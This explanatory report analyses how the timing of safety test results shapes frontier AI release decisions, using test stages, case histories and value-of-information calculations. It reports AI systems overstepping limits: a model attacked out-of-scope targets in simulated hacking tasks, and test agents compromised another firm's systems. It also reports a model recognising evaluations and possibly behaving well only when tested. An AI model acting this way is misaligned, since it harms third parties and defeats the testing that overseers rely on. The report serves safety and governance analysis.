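# How the timing of safety test results affects decisions to release frontier AI models

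## What safety tests show and when their results arrive

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time, such as the models behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its developer, the company that builds it, releases it by offering it to customers or the public through an online service, or by publishing its weights, the numbers produced by training, so that anyone with suitable hardware can run it. Before release, the developer tests whether the model could cause harm, for instance by helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or by taking damaging actions that nobody asked for. These tests take time, and a result can only change decisions that are still open when it arrives. The decisions about when to test and when to release are therefore linked, and the developer usually makes both before it knows what harm the model can do.

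Many developers have published a safety framework, a set of rules on which risks the company tests for and what it does about the results. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to the updated version of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), a comparison by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. Nine of the twelve frameworks gave conditions for halting a deployment, and eight gave conditions for halting development.

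Most frameworks set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if no release is planned. A test result that arrives just before release can therefore still be in time if it shows that a model has reached High, but it is late for the development safeguards required at Critical.

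### The main kinds of test

Dangerous-capability tests measure the worst a model could help someone do, or could do by itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes three designs. The least demanding compares the new model's scores on standard tests with those of a model that the developer has already judged safe enough. A more thorough design tests for one skill, such as laboratory competence, whose absence experts believe holds attackers back. The most demanding simulates a long part of an attack. For example, novices might work through a series of biological procedures with the model's help while a control group uses ordinary online resources. The difference between the groups' performance is the "uplift" the model gives.

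Alignment tests check whether a model with freedom to act behaves as its developer and users intended. Testers put the model in a simulated office or research project and look for deception, sabotage or actions it wasn't permitted to take. Safeguard tests check whether a model's refusals, filters and monitors work. In red-teaming, experts act as attackers and try to provoke harm by any route they can think of, so it is good at finding problems that nobody had listed beforehand.

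Different kinds of safety tests belong at different stages of development. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on pre-deployment tests places tests of a model's maximum capability after the model is trained to follow instructions and before the developer adds guardrails, because the model is most capable then. Developers can test safeguards only once they exist, and should repeat those tests when they train the model further or give it a new tool.

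### One model from training to use

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published enough about its last weeks of development to follow it through the usual stages.

During training, a developer can save and test unfinished versions of the model, called snapshots. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, the company tests several snapshots and bases its final judgement on both the release candidate and the trend leading up to it. Early results are rough. Frontier Model Forum warns that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a benchmark will translate into real-world ability, and that some benchmarks are not very informative before fine-tuning. But the developer has more options at this stage than at any later one, because it can still alter the training data, tighten security, or slow or stop the training.

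In early August 2026, after a few days of testing Astra, along with expert assessments, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company then paused internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. OpenAI also slowed training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) cites as reasons the Astra results and an incident that summer in which agents in one of OpenAI's own cyber tests compromised the systems of another firm, Hugging Face. The slowdown included a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training by reward) on OpenAI's latest models intended for deployment, and its largest planned run was still on hold when the post appeared.

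The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it. According to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026), this stage lasts weeks or months before a possible release and includes safety testing and further development. Some models are never released, as *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) notes. Staff often work with fewer restrictions than customers will have. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) lists as examples "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and permission to launch training runs or change experimental code. The developer learns how the model behaves on real work over long sessions, and can still withdraw staff access, write new tests or postpone the release.

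METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues that companies should test a model before widespread internal use at the latest. Before any customer has seen the model, thieves can steal its weights, employees can misuse it, and the model itself can take harmful actions. The risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist, even if the company stops using the model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company ran an alignment evaluation that could block internal use, then restricted access for a period before more employees could use the model as a coding agent.

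Pre-release tests cover the final version of a model or one close to it, often with its safeguards in place. By then the model's basic abilities are settled, and the open questions are whether to release it, with which safeguards, and to whom. For Astra, the additional tests turned "cannot rule out" into a firm finding of Critical. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published two days before the release, reports that the company had delayed parts of development and release while it strengthened protections, and that only a group of testers would get the most advanced cyber functions at first.

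External evaluators, testers from outside the company, usually start work around the same time. They can check the developer's results and find things it did not look for. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, gave Astra difficult simulated hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that the model attacked targets outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. How much evaluators can find depends partly on the testing window, the time they have with a model before the decision their results are meant to inform. Apollo Research, another external evaluator, had a testing window of three days.

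In a limited release, a small, chosen group gets access before the general public or instead of it. Anthropic (2026) released one model in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted partners. When developers release a model, they normally publish a system card, a report on the model's tests and their results. Anthropic also writes risk reports, which each cover all its models and follow a separate schedule, so a new model does not necessarily come with a new risk report.

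After release, monitoring shows how people use the model and how it behaves. OpenAI runs automated monitors whenever Astra uses software tools for outside customers. If they detect a problem, the company can tighten safeguards, restrict accounts or withdraw the model, as long as it has not released the weights. Test results can also change after release. On 22 September, nearly three weeks after the launch, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on a set of health evaluations because it had misconfigured the original runs.

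### Four dates

Evidence about a harm has four dates that are easily confused: when the harm becomes possible, when the developer runs the test, when the company knows the result, and when outsiders learn of it. There can be a delay between any two consecutive dates without delays between the others. For example, on 1 March, late in training, a hypothetical model called Kestrel becomes able to guide a beginner through a dangerous laboratory procedure. Its developer gives staff access on 15 March and releases the model on 15 April.

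| | Harm becomes possible | Test begins | Company knows the result | Outsiders learn of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late test | 1 March | 1 May | 1 May | 1 May |
| Slow test | 1 March | 1 March | 1 May | 1 May |
| Late disclosure | 1 March | 1 March | 1 March | 1 May |

In every row, outsiders learn the result sixteen days after the release, and they could not tell the rows apart without further information. The developer's situation, however, differs greatly between them. With the late test, it gave staff access to Kestrel and released it with no evidence and no results pending. With the slow test, it also had no evidence on 15 April, but it knew that a result was coming and could have waited. With the late disclosure, it knew about the danger when it released the model, and only customers and governments had to make decisions without that knowledge. The discovery lag, the time from a harm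 becoming possible to the developer learning of it, is two months for the late test and the slow test and zero for the late disclosure.

These dates can come in a different order. A test in February might correctly find nothing, and the developer might then make the harm possible in March by connecting Kestrel to new tools. Or Kestrel might already have the ability in February and the test might miss it. This would be a false negative, a result that shows no problem when there is one, and the company would have its test result but not yet know about the ability.

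All four dates are rarely known in real cases. For Astra the last three are known and close together: a few days of tests, a conclusion one night and a public statement the next day. The date when the model first had the ability is not known. Tests on successive snapshots could place it between the last snapshot that fell short and the first that did not, but OpenAI has not given such an interval. Disclosure took longer for an unreleased model that OpenAI built to work unsupervised for long stretches. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), posted on 20 July, described failures during internal use. By then the company had paused access, built new safeguards and, several weeks before the post, restored limited access. Outsiders are unlikely to notice such an episode themselves because, as *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* points out, internal use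 produces none of the signals that come with a public release.

### Why evidence comes late

Sometimes the test has not been run, which can be a reasonable choice. A Frontier Model Forum report argues that misuse by people with few resources usually becomes a serious concern only with wide deployment, so tests for it can wait until close to release. The report makes an exception for models that might act unexpectedly on their own, deceive their testers or be valuable to a sophisticated thief. Those dangers can arise before release, so a test in the final week may come months too late.

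Other tests are under way but slow. Comparisons based on automated benchmarks take days. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that checking whether a model near a threshold of concern lacks a particular skill takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if something worrying turns up. Simulated attacks with human participants are so resource-intensive that the Forum doubts they are feasible for every model, and Anthropic may omit uplift trials for models that do not advance the frontier. A developer can start testing sooner, but on a version that will still change. It can also install safeguards strong enough for any plausible result and run the detailed tests during a limited deployment.

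Some harms appear only in use. OpenAI ran its existing evaluations on its long-running model, but they did not capture the failures that employees later encountered. Many safety controls checked one action at a time, whereas the failures arose over long sequences of steps that could each look acceptable. Running the old tests for another month would probably not have helped. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In 41 to 51 per cent of samples, depending on how much reasoning the settings allowed, Apollo found statements in Astra's reasoning that it was under evaluation. Because of this and the short testing window, Apollo did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour it saw as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

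The reason a failure is discovered late can change from one model to the next. OpenAI turned failures from internal use into new evaluations, and reports that improvement on them was accompanied by safer behaviour in later use. This is the company's own account, and it supports its preference for learning through gradual deployment. If it is right, a developer can test its next model for a failure that only use could reveal in the previous one, and if that failure is discovered late again, it will be because nobody ran the test. Postponing a release gives a slow test time to finish, but does not help if nobody has scheduled the test. When a harm shows up only in use, postponing the release also delays its discovery, unless employees or a small outside group keep using the model in the meantime.

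## When a test result is worth waiting for

When a test result is a few weeks away, whether the developer should hold the release for it depends on what the company would do with the result. Decision theorists measure this by the value of information, which is how much learning something first improves a decision on average. It equals the expected value (the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by probability) of the best choice with the result, minus the expected value of the best choice without it. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* cites Robert Schlaifer's 1959 work for the usual version, which measures the gain in money.

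A test result has no value if the developer would do the same thing whatever the result. If a company has promised a launch on 1 June and would go ahead even after the worst possible finding, a test that finishes on 31 May cannot improve the launch decision. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) derives this for a firm that runs an AI agent and pays people to grade the agent's work. In the paper's model, the grades have no value if the firm cannot make repairs or has fixed its repair schedule in advance, however many sessions the graders review. They also have no value if repairs are free and the firm has the staff to make all of them, because it would repair everything regardless of the grades.

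### A worked example

A developer expects a release to bring in 100 (millions of dollars, say). There is a 10 per cent chance that the model has a hidden defect, which would cost 600 after a release. Each week of waiting costs 4, whatever the tests find. If the developer never releases the model, it gets 0. The example assumes for now that the developer bears the whole loss and doesn't release the model if it finds the defect.

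Releasing today is worth 100 − 0.1 × 600 = 40 on average. That is better than 0, so a developer with no evidence would release.

A perfect test would come out clean nine times in ten, and the developer would release the model and earn 100. The tenth time, the test would find the defect, and the developer would hold the model back and earn 0. The average is 90, which is 50 more than the average from releasing today. Each week of delay loses 4, so the result is worth waiting for up to 12.5 weeks. The whole gain comes from the one case in ten in which the result changes the decision. In that case the developer gives up 100 but avoids a loss of 600, which saves 500, or 50 when averaged over all ten cases.

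Real tests miss some defects. Suppose that the test catches 60 per cent of them and never raises a false alarm. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 have the defect. The developer finds it in 60 and releases the other 940 models, including 40 defective ones. The average value per model is now 0.94 × 100 − 0.04 × 600 = 70, which is 30 more than without the test, so the result is worth waiting up to 7.5 weeks for. A clean result lowers the chance of a defect from 10 per cent to 40 in 940, or 4.3 per cent.

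False alarms reduce the value further, because the developer loses 100 each time it keeps back a sound model. If the test also flags 10 per cent of sound models, it is worth 21, which justifies a wait of up to 5.25 weeks. If it flags a third of them, it is worth nothing, because a flagged model then has a one-in-six chance of being defective. At that probability the expected loss from a defect is exactly 100, so releasing the model and keeping it back are equally good.

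One in six is also the starting probability at which a perfect test is worth most. Its value there is 83, or almost 21 weeks. The test would be worth 1.25 weeks if the developer thought a defect only 1 per cent likely, and 2.5 weeks at 90 per cent, because the developer would nearly always be right to release without it in the first case and to keep the model back in the second. *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information* (Bickel, 2008) reports a similar result, published by Mehrez and Stulman in 1982, that perfect information is worth most when accepting and rejecting a project look equally good. Their result covers only cases in which the whole range of outcomes moves up or down without changing shape.

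A developer that finds a defect can often repair it. If a repair costs 20 and the developer can then release, the perfect test is worth 58, or 14.5 weeks of delay. The test is worth less if a safeguard costing 20 would prevent the loss whether or not anybody has found the defect. The developer can then install the safeguard today and release for a guaranteed 80. The test's only benefit is a nine-in-ten chance of avoiding an unnecessary safeguard, which is worth 18, or 4.5 weeks of delay. This is a reason to install strict safeguards first and run the detailed tests later.

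### When the developer bears only part of the loss

Much of the harm from a model can fall on people other than its developer. If nothing else in the example changes, the developer's own calculation depends on its share of the 600.

| Share of the loss that the developer bears | Releasing now is worth | With a perfect test | Longest wait for the perfect test | Longest wait for the 60% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
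| 100% | 40 | 90 | 12.5 weeks | 7.5 weeks |
| 25% | 85 | 90 | 1.25 weeks | 0.75 weeks |
| 10% | 94 | 94 | 0 | 0 |

If the developer bears 25 per cent of the loss, a defective release brings in 100 but loses it 150. It would still withhold a model it knew to be defective, but knowing would save it only 50, and only in one case in ten. If it bears 10 per cent, it loses 60 and still comes out ahead, so it would release the model even if it knew about the defect. No safety test, however accurate, would then be worth a day's delay to the developer. The threshold is a share of one-sixth, at which the developer's part of the loss equals its income from the release.

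If 100, 600 and 4 are also society's total gains and losses, waiting up to 12.5 weeks is still best for society. But customers may gain more from the model than they pay for it, in which case society loses more from a delay than the developer does. Environmental economists have studied a similar conflict over land and natural resources. *Options, Quasi Options, and the Opportunity to Develop a Resource of Environmental Value* finds that private decision-makers choose a larger investment than is best for society. If a planner can control only the timing of an oversized project, it should wait for lower environmental costs than it would require for a project of the right size.

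Apart from the delay and the cost of the test, a result can't leave a developer worse off if the developer is free to ignore it. This no longer holds if a bad result triggers legal or other duties.

### Testing in steps

Test results often arrive piece by piece, and the developer can reconsider after each one. The theory of such decisions began in wartime, when the US Navy compared projectile designs by firing a number of rounds that statisticians had fixed in advance. A captain objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer much sooner. Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis took the problem to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945) gives the experimenter three choices after every observation: accept the hypothesis, reject it, or make another observation. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Arrow, Blackwell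 and Girshick, 1949) assigned losses to wrong actions and to further sampling, which made stopping an economic decision. Similarly, a developer can release the model, keep it back or test for another week, and it should keep testing as long as the evidence it expects is worth more than the wait.

Suppose in the example that each week of tests has a 20 per cent chance of exposing the defect if there is one, and that the developer again bears the whole loss. The first week is worth 0.1 × 0.2 × 500 = 10 and costs 4. After a clean week the chance of a defect is 8.2 per cent, so the second week is worth 8.2. The third is worth 6.6, the fourth 5.4, the fifth 4.4 and the sixth 3.5, which is less than it costs. The developer should therefore test for up to five weeks and release the model if it has found nothing, with a 3.5 per cent chance that the model is defective. If the defect turns up in the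 second week, the developer can stop testing and save the cost of the other three. If a week of waiting cost 8, perhaps because a rival was about to launch, the developer should stop after two clean weeks.

Software engineers have used the same reasoning for decades. *When Should One Stop Testing Software?* (2016) explains a rule that Dalal and Mallows published in 1988 for large programs with many faults. Another day of testing costs *f*, including the income lost by not releasing. Each fault found before release saves *c*, because later repairs are more expensive. If *R* faults remain and the team finds any given one at a rate of μ per day, another day saves about μ × *R* × *c*. The team should stop once this is no more than *f*, which happens when about *f*/(*c*μ) faults remain. In a simulated program with 1,250 faults, *c* was a fifth of *f* and μ was about 0.02, so the team should have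 stopped on day 82, with 989 faults found and about 261 left. If *c* had equaled *f*, the team should have kept testing until only about 52 were left before releasing the program.

A developer may need to consider several weeks of testing together, because one week's result can be too weak to change its decision. Suppose the developer starts from a 30 per cent chance of a defect. It would not release today, since that would lose 80 on average. One clean week would lower the chance to about 26 per cent, still far above the release threshold of one in six. The first week's test is therefore worth nothing on its own, and a developer that looked only one week ahead would never start testing. Ten clean weeks would lower the chance to 4.4 per cent, and the developer would release. The ten weeks of testing together are worth 54, while waiting for them would lose at most 40.

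Radner and Stiglitz described this effect in 1984. *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information* (2024) gives the usual explanation, which is that with a limited number of possible actions, each is best over a range of beliefs, so a little evidence may not change which action is best. Frazier and Powell (2010), in *Paradoxes in Learning and the Marginal Value of Information*, show that the problem also arises when a decision-maker must divide a testing budget among several alternatives and pick the best. The safe method is to compare stopping now with the best plan for continuing, over as many weeks as that plan may take.

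Testing in steps also requires results that arrive soon enough to act on. *Sequential Analysis*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the example of a social policy whose effects nobody can assess for five years. An uplift trial with novices has a similar, smaller problem if the researchers analyse it only at the end. The developer then has to decide about the whole trial at once, as with the single tests above.

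### Irreversible releases and option value

A developer that has published a model's weights cannot get them back. Economists first studied such irreversible decisions about land. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, asked when to develop a natural area that nobody could restore afterwards. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) sets out the argument in two periods. Developing the land in the first period also settles its use in the second, while preserving it leaves the choice open until the second period, when the value of each use is known.

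The option value is the worth of keeping that choice open. Fisher calculates it as the average result if the owner learns the facts and then picks the better use in each case, minus the average result if the owner picks whichever use looks better on average without learning the facts. The option value cannot be negative, because an owner who has learned the facts can still make the choice they would have made without them.

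Releasing a model corresponds to building on the land. A developer that decides by the average payoff releases the model and gets 40, while one that decides after a perfect test gets 90. The difference, 50, is both the option value and the value of the perfect test. Once the developer publishes the weights, the option value is gone.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's 1994 book applies the idea to business investment. In Fisher's version of their model, a firm can build a factory now or wait one period to see whether the price of its product rises or falls. Building now may be profitable on average, but waiting can be better because the firm can avoid building if the price falls. Fisher shows that the factory and natural area problems are mathematically the same. The ability to postpone and the information gained by waiting each have value only because the firm has the other.

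The OECD's guidance on cost-benefit analysis lists the same conditions: uncertainty and irreversibility change the decision rule if there is also an opportunity to learn. In *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment*, Bernanke (1980) gives the rule for investors, who should commit only when they would lose more by deferring than the expected value of the information they would gain. A developer that waits twelve weeks without testing anything loses 48 and learns nothing, so it would have done better to give up the release, which was worth only 40.

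The value of a pause also depends on how fast the developer learns during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models pauses in AI development. In its main scenario, a month's pause at the start of a period of rapid progress removes 0.117 from the cumulative hazard, the model's running total of risk. If the developer moves computing power from other research into safety research during the pause, it learns 2.16 times as fast and the pause removes 0.255. Later months reduce risk less, and by about month 16 the existing AI model is dangerous enough that an ordinary pause adds more risk than the learning removes. If the developer uses its computing power only to run models, it learns at half the usual speed and reaches that point about a month earlier. These figures depend on one scenario's assumptions, but they illustrate why a pause needs a research plan.

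At the other extreme, some decisions can be undone at no cost. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that uncertainty then has no effect on timing, and the investor need only compare current income with current costs. A model that customers use through an online service is between these extremes. The developer can withdraw the model, and may be able to learn from the release while tests continue, but cannot undo harm that has already happened.

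Waiting can also do irreversible harm. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) models the release of open weights to attackers and defenders, both of whom can eventually find substitutes for the model. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes sooner than defenders do, withholding the model delays defenders more. An attack that defenders could have stopped with the model may do permanent damage, so a developer cannot assume that releasing the model later would undo the effects of withholding it.

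*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a model of companies that adopt AI, repeats a warning from earlier research that a delay creates an option only if there is a credible right to act later, a limit to the losses in the meantime and a real decision at the end. A developer that postpones a launch by a month but will launch on the new date regardless meets none of these conditions.

### Where the calculation fails

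Developers often lack the numbers that these calculations need. Even the cost of a week's delay is uncertain. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic model of AI release, assumes that this cost varies by company and release and can't be observed directly, so it uses a range of values. The longest worthwhile wait depends heavily on this cost. If a week costs 2 instead of 4, the perfect test in the example is worth waiting up to 25 weeks for.

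The probability of a defect is harder to estimate, but a developer can sometimes do the calculation without knowing it exactly. A developer that thinks 2 per cent and 18 per cent are equally likely can use the average, 10 per cent, and get the same 12.5 weeks for a perfect test. The calculation fails when nobody can defend any particular average.

This is a serious problem when the possible loss is very large. Suppose the defect would cause a loss of 60,000 and has a probability of one in 1,000. The expected loss is 60, as before, and the perfect test is worth waiting about 15 weeks for. At one in 10,000, it is worth waiting a week and a half. At one in 100, the developer should not release without the test and could wait almost 25 weeks for it. A developer would need records from thousands of comparable releases to tell these probabilities apart. The same difficulty arises for open weights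 in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, where the ranking of release policies depends as much on the benefits and the harm from extreme outcomes as on how fast people find substitutes. Each real decision would need its own estimates.

A company also cannot lose more than it owns, so its share of any loss above that amount shrinks as the loss grows. If a disaster causes a loss of 60,000, a developer worth 1,000 loses only 1,000. At a probability of one in 1,000, the perfect test is then worth a wait of less than two days to the developer, but 15 weeks when the whole loss is counted.

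Comparing expected values also makes a one-in-1,000 chance of losing 60,000 look no worse than a certain loss of 60. Many people would reject that if the 60,000 stood for a catastrophe. Analysts can replace money with utility, a scale that can give extra weight to very bad outcomes. But *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* advises against using the expected gain in utility to compare the value of information across decisions when attitudes to risk matter.

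Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) found the existing theory of risk management unsatisfactory when evidence about the possible damage is still arriving. They discuss the precautionary principle, which appears in international treaties and declarations. Under this principle, a lack of full scientific certainty does not justify postponing measures against serious and irreversible damage. For an AI developer, such a measure could be delaying a release, but the principle does not specify for how long.

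The test's error rate may also be unknown. If the test in the example might catch anything from 20 to 90 per cent of defects, it is worth a wait of between 2.5 and 11.25 weeks, and a clean result leaves a 1 to 8 per cent chance of a defect. To measure the rate, testers need models that they know to be defective, which may not exist for a new kind of danger. Software engineers faced a milder form of this problem. *Some Graphical Aids for Deciding When to Stop Testing Software* (1990) explains that the 1988 rule relied on a known pattern of fault discovery, which is reasonable when the same groups keep building and testing similar modules. The 1990 version updates its estimate of the pattern as testers find faults. That works for a program with hundreds of faults, but a developer looking for one rare and severe defect has almost no data with which to update the estimate.

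The model may also change while the developer waits. *When to stop testing for large software systems with changing code* (Dalal and McIntosh, 1994) describes the assumption that code stays frozen during testing as common and usually unwarranted. Zhang and Esposito estimated how quickly evidence goes out of date for an AI agent that interviews job applicants. After about five weeks, their uncertainty about its reliability was as large as the biggest change they had seen from any update. The estimate is imprecise and comes from a product already in use, so it may not apply to a frontier model before release. They also found that two reviewers who graded the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations, more than the agent's improvement over five months (0.53). A firm that switched to a stricter reviewer could therefore have wrongly concluded that the agent had become worse.

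Repeating a test helps only if the test misses defects by chance. After one clean result from the test that catches 60 per cent of defects, a second run with the same odds would be worth waiting another 3.2 weeks for. But if the model behaves well because it recognises the test, the second run will also come out clean, and the developer will gain nothing by waiting. Repeated clean results look the same in both cases, so a developer that suspects that the model recognises the test should use the extra weeks to run a different test.

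## Learning about harm by waiting and by releasing

Waiting helps a developer that can find a harm in the laboratory, but if the harm can be found only through use, an earlier release may be the fastest way to learn about it. Two economic models disagree about how quickly society should adopt AI, largely because they make opposite assumptions about where the evidence comes from. Both models assume a planner who counts everyone's gains and losses across a whole economy, rather than a company with a launch date, but much of their reasoning also applies to a single release.

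### When only use reveals the harm

In *How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption*, Gans (2025) responds to proposals to delay AI until its potential harms are fully understood. He argues that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about them. The article's manuscript (Gans, 2024) develops this argument with a two-period model.

In the first period, a regulator chooses the rate of adoption, *x*, between 0 and 1. Each unit of adoption brings a benefit *b*. If AI is harmful, each unit also does damage *d*, which is larger than *b*. The regulator initially believes that AI is harmful with probability μ. If it is, the chance of finding out by the end of the period equals *x*, so the regulator learns nothing without some adoption. If the regulator finds no harm in that period, the probability that AI is harmful falls to μ(1 − *x*)/(μ(1 −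 *x*) + 1 − μ). If *x* is 0.5 and μ is 20 per cent, it falls to 11 per cent.

Suppose first that the regulator can reverse adoption. Let *b* be 5 and *d* be 30, and count both periods equally. A regulator who could never learn would adopt AI if the probability of harm were below *b*/*d*, or one in six. If the probability is 20 per cent, full adoption loses 1 on average in the first period (5 − 0.2 × 30), but the regulator then knows whether AI is harmful. If it is harmless, the second period brings 5. If it is harmful, the regulator stops and gets 0. The second period is therefore worth 4 on average and the whole plan is worth 3, compared with 0 for never adopting AI.

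If the second period counts for a fraction δ of the first, full adoption is worth *b* − μ*d* + δ(1 − μ)*b*, which is positive when μ is below (1 + δ)*b*/(*d* + δ*b*). (The manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, which does not follow from its payoff equation.) With the numbers above, the limit is 28.6 per cent. When μ is between one in six and 28.6 per cent, the regulator accepts an expected loss in the first period in exchange for the information, but above 28.6 per cent that loss outweighs the information's value.

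If adoption is irreversible, the regulator can expand it in the second period but cannot reduce it, even after learning of harm. With the same numbers, full adoption is best only if the probability of harm is below 9 per cent. The best adoption rate is 90 per cent when the probability is 10 per cent, 46 per cent when it is 18 per cent, and zero once it passes about 19 per cent. (The manuscript's cut-off would be 23 per cent, but just below that level the adoption it recommends is worth less than no adoption.) Irreversibility therefore makes an optimistic regulator adopt less, though a mildly pessimistic one still adopts some in order to learn.

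Gans compares this with "lab learning", in which the chance of discovering harm does not depend on adoption. The table shows how each kind of learning affects first-period adoption, relative to a regulator who cannot learn. "Optimistic" means that AI looks worth adopting on the initial evidence.

| Source of evidence | Reversible adoption | Irreversible adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
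| Laboratory | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

### When evidence comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a much more cautious conclusion. In their model, each sector of the economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have disastrous uses. If it does, the disaster happens at a random date, and some sectors that have switched cannot switch back. The damage is proportional to the technology's capability.

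Each year without a disaster lowers the probability, μ, that the new technology is disastrous. The planner should move a sector to the technology once the extra output today exceeds μ × λ × η × *L*, where λ is the rate at which a disaster would arrive, η is the chance that the sector could not switch back, and *L* is the loss if it could not. As μ falls, more sectors qualify, starting with those where a disaster would do the least damage. Under reasonable conditions, adoption is slow at first and speeds up later.

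In a numerical example, a new technology has an initial 20 per cent probability of being disastrous, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors could not switch back to the old technology. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, but almost 60 years if the new one grows by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress slows adoption because it increases the damage a disaster would do, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

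The slow pace depends on Acemoglu and Lensman's explicit assumption that society learns at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. In their example, 20 years without a disaster would lower the probability from 20 to about 8 per cent even if nobody had adopted the technology. In Gans's main model, the probability would stay at 20 per cent after 20 years without adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption mainly as a simplification, and add that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is fully rolled out. They also concede that early adoption "may increase risks or may facilitate learning".

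The models also differ in their assumptions about irreversibility. If every sector could immediately switch back to the old technology, η would be zero, and the planner would have no reason to hold back a new technology that already produced more.

Neither assumption about learning fits every harm. Gans suggests that laboratory evidence works well when the process being studied is the same inside and outside the laboratory, as with drugs or building materials. It works less well when people change their behaviour in response to a technology. Students, for instance, may lose motivation once AI can do their assignments, but may also gain from new kinds of tutoring. By this standard, a developer can use a trial to learn whether a model helps novices with a dangerous biological procedure, without releasing the model to customers. A trial is less likely to show how millions of people will come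 to depend on the model for advice.

Gans also has in mind harms such as misinformation, job losses and cyberattacks, which society can survive and respond to. If a harm is catastrophic, the regulator may learn about it from the event it most wanted to prevent.

### Releasing while the test runs

A developer can also release a model and keep testing it. This helps only if the release is reversible, meaning that the developer can withdraw or change the model in time to stop further harm.

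In the previous section's example, releasing the model brings a benefit of 100, each week of waiting loses 4, and there is a 10 per cent chance of a defect that would cause harm of 600. Suppose now that the model is used for 20 weeks, with a benefit of 5 a week and, if it is defective, harm of 30 a week. A perfect test will give its result after five weeks.

If the developer waits for the result, it gets 90 on average minus 20 for the delay, or 70. If it releases the model today and withdraws it after a bad result, a sound model brings in 100. A defective one brings in 25 over five weeks and causes 150 of harm, for a net loss of 125. The average is 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 125 = 77.5, so releasing first is better.

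| Plan | Harm spread over 20 weeks | All harm in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| Wait five weeks for the result | 70 | 70 |
| Release now, withdraw after a bad result | 77.5 | 32.5 |
| Release now, no withdrawal possible | 40 | 40 |

If all the harm occurs in the first week, the test comes too late to prevent any of it. Releasing a defective model then loses 575, and releasing first is worth 32.5. This is less than the value of a release that can't be withdrawn, because withdrawing the model after the harm is done gives up 15 weeks of benefit. A developer could keep that benefit by leaving the model in use, but waiting would still have been far better.

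When harm is gradual, the developer should release first if the probability of a defect times the net weekly loss from using a defective model is less than the weekly loss from waiting. A week of waiting loses 4 whether or not the model is defective. A week of use loses 25 if the model is defective (30 of harm minus 5 of benefit), or 2.5 when multiplied by the probability of a defect. The two losses would be equal at a probability of 16 per cent. The length of the test does not affect this choice. A ten-week test would double the advantage of releasing first from 7.5 to 15. The rule applies when harm accrues evenly, withdrawal stops it completely, and the better plan is worth more than never releasing the model.

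At a probability of 20 per cent, waiting is worth 60 and releasing first is worth 55, so the developer should wait for the laboratory results. Now suppose the model and its risks are the same, but no laboratory test can find the defect, while five weeks of use will reveal it. Waiting five weeks then loses 20 in value and teaches the developer nothing. Releasing the model is still worth 55, compared with 0 for withholding it, so the developer should release it.

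A weaker test strengthens the case for releasing first. If the test catches only 60 per cent of defects, waiting is worth 50 and releasing first is worth 62.5, a gap of 12.5 instead of the 7.5 with a perfect test. The other 40 per cent of defects reach customers under either plan, so waiting prevents less harm. Doubts about whether the developer can withdraw the model weaken the case for releasing first. With a perfect test, the two plans are equally good if there is a one-in-five chance that withdrawal is impossible, and waiting is better if the chance is higher.

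The developer's interests can also distort the choice. If it bears a quarter of the harm, a defective model costs it 7.5 a week and brings in 5. That net loss of 2.5 is less than the 4 it loses by waiting, so it would rather release first, however likely a defect is. For society, which bears all the harm, waiting is better once the probability of a defect exceeds 16 per cent. A company may therefore release a model too early even if it is right that it must release the model to learn.

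### What developers have been able to take back

A developer that has published a model's weights can delete them from its own site, but it cannot delete the copies people have downloaded. It also cannot routinely see how people use those copies, so it learns less from the release than it would from a service it runs itself. It is safer to offer the model through an online service during the test and publish the weights only after a clean result. In the example, this keeps the value at 77.5 if the service brings as much benefit in those five weeks as the weights would have.

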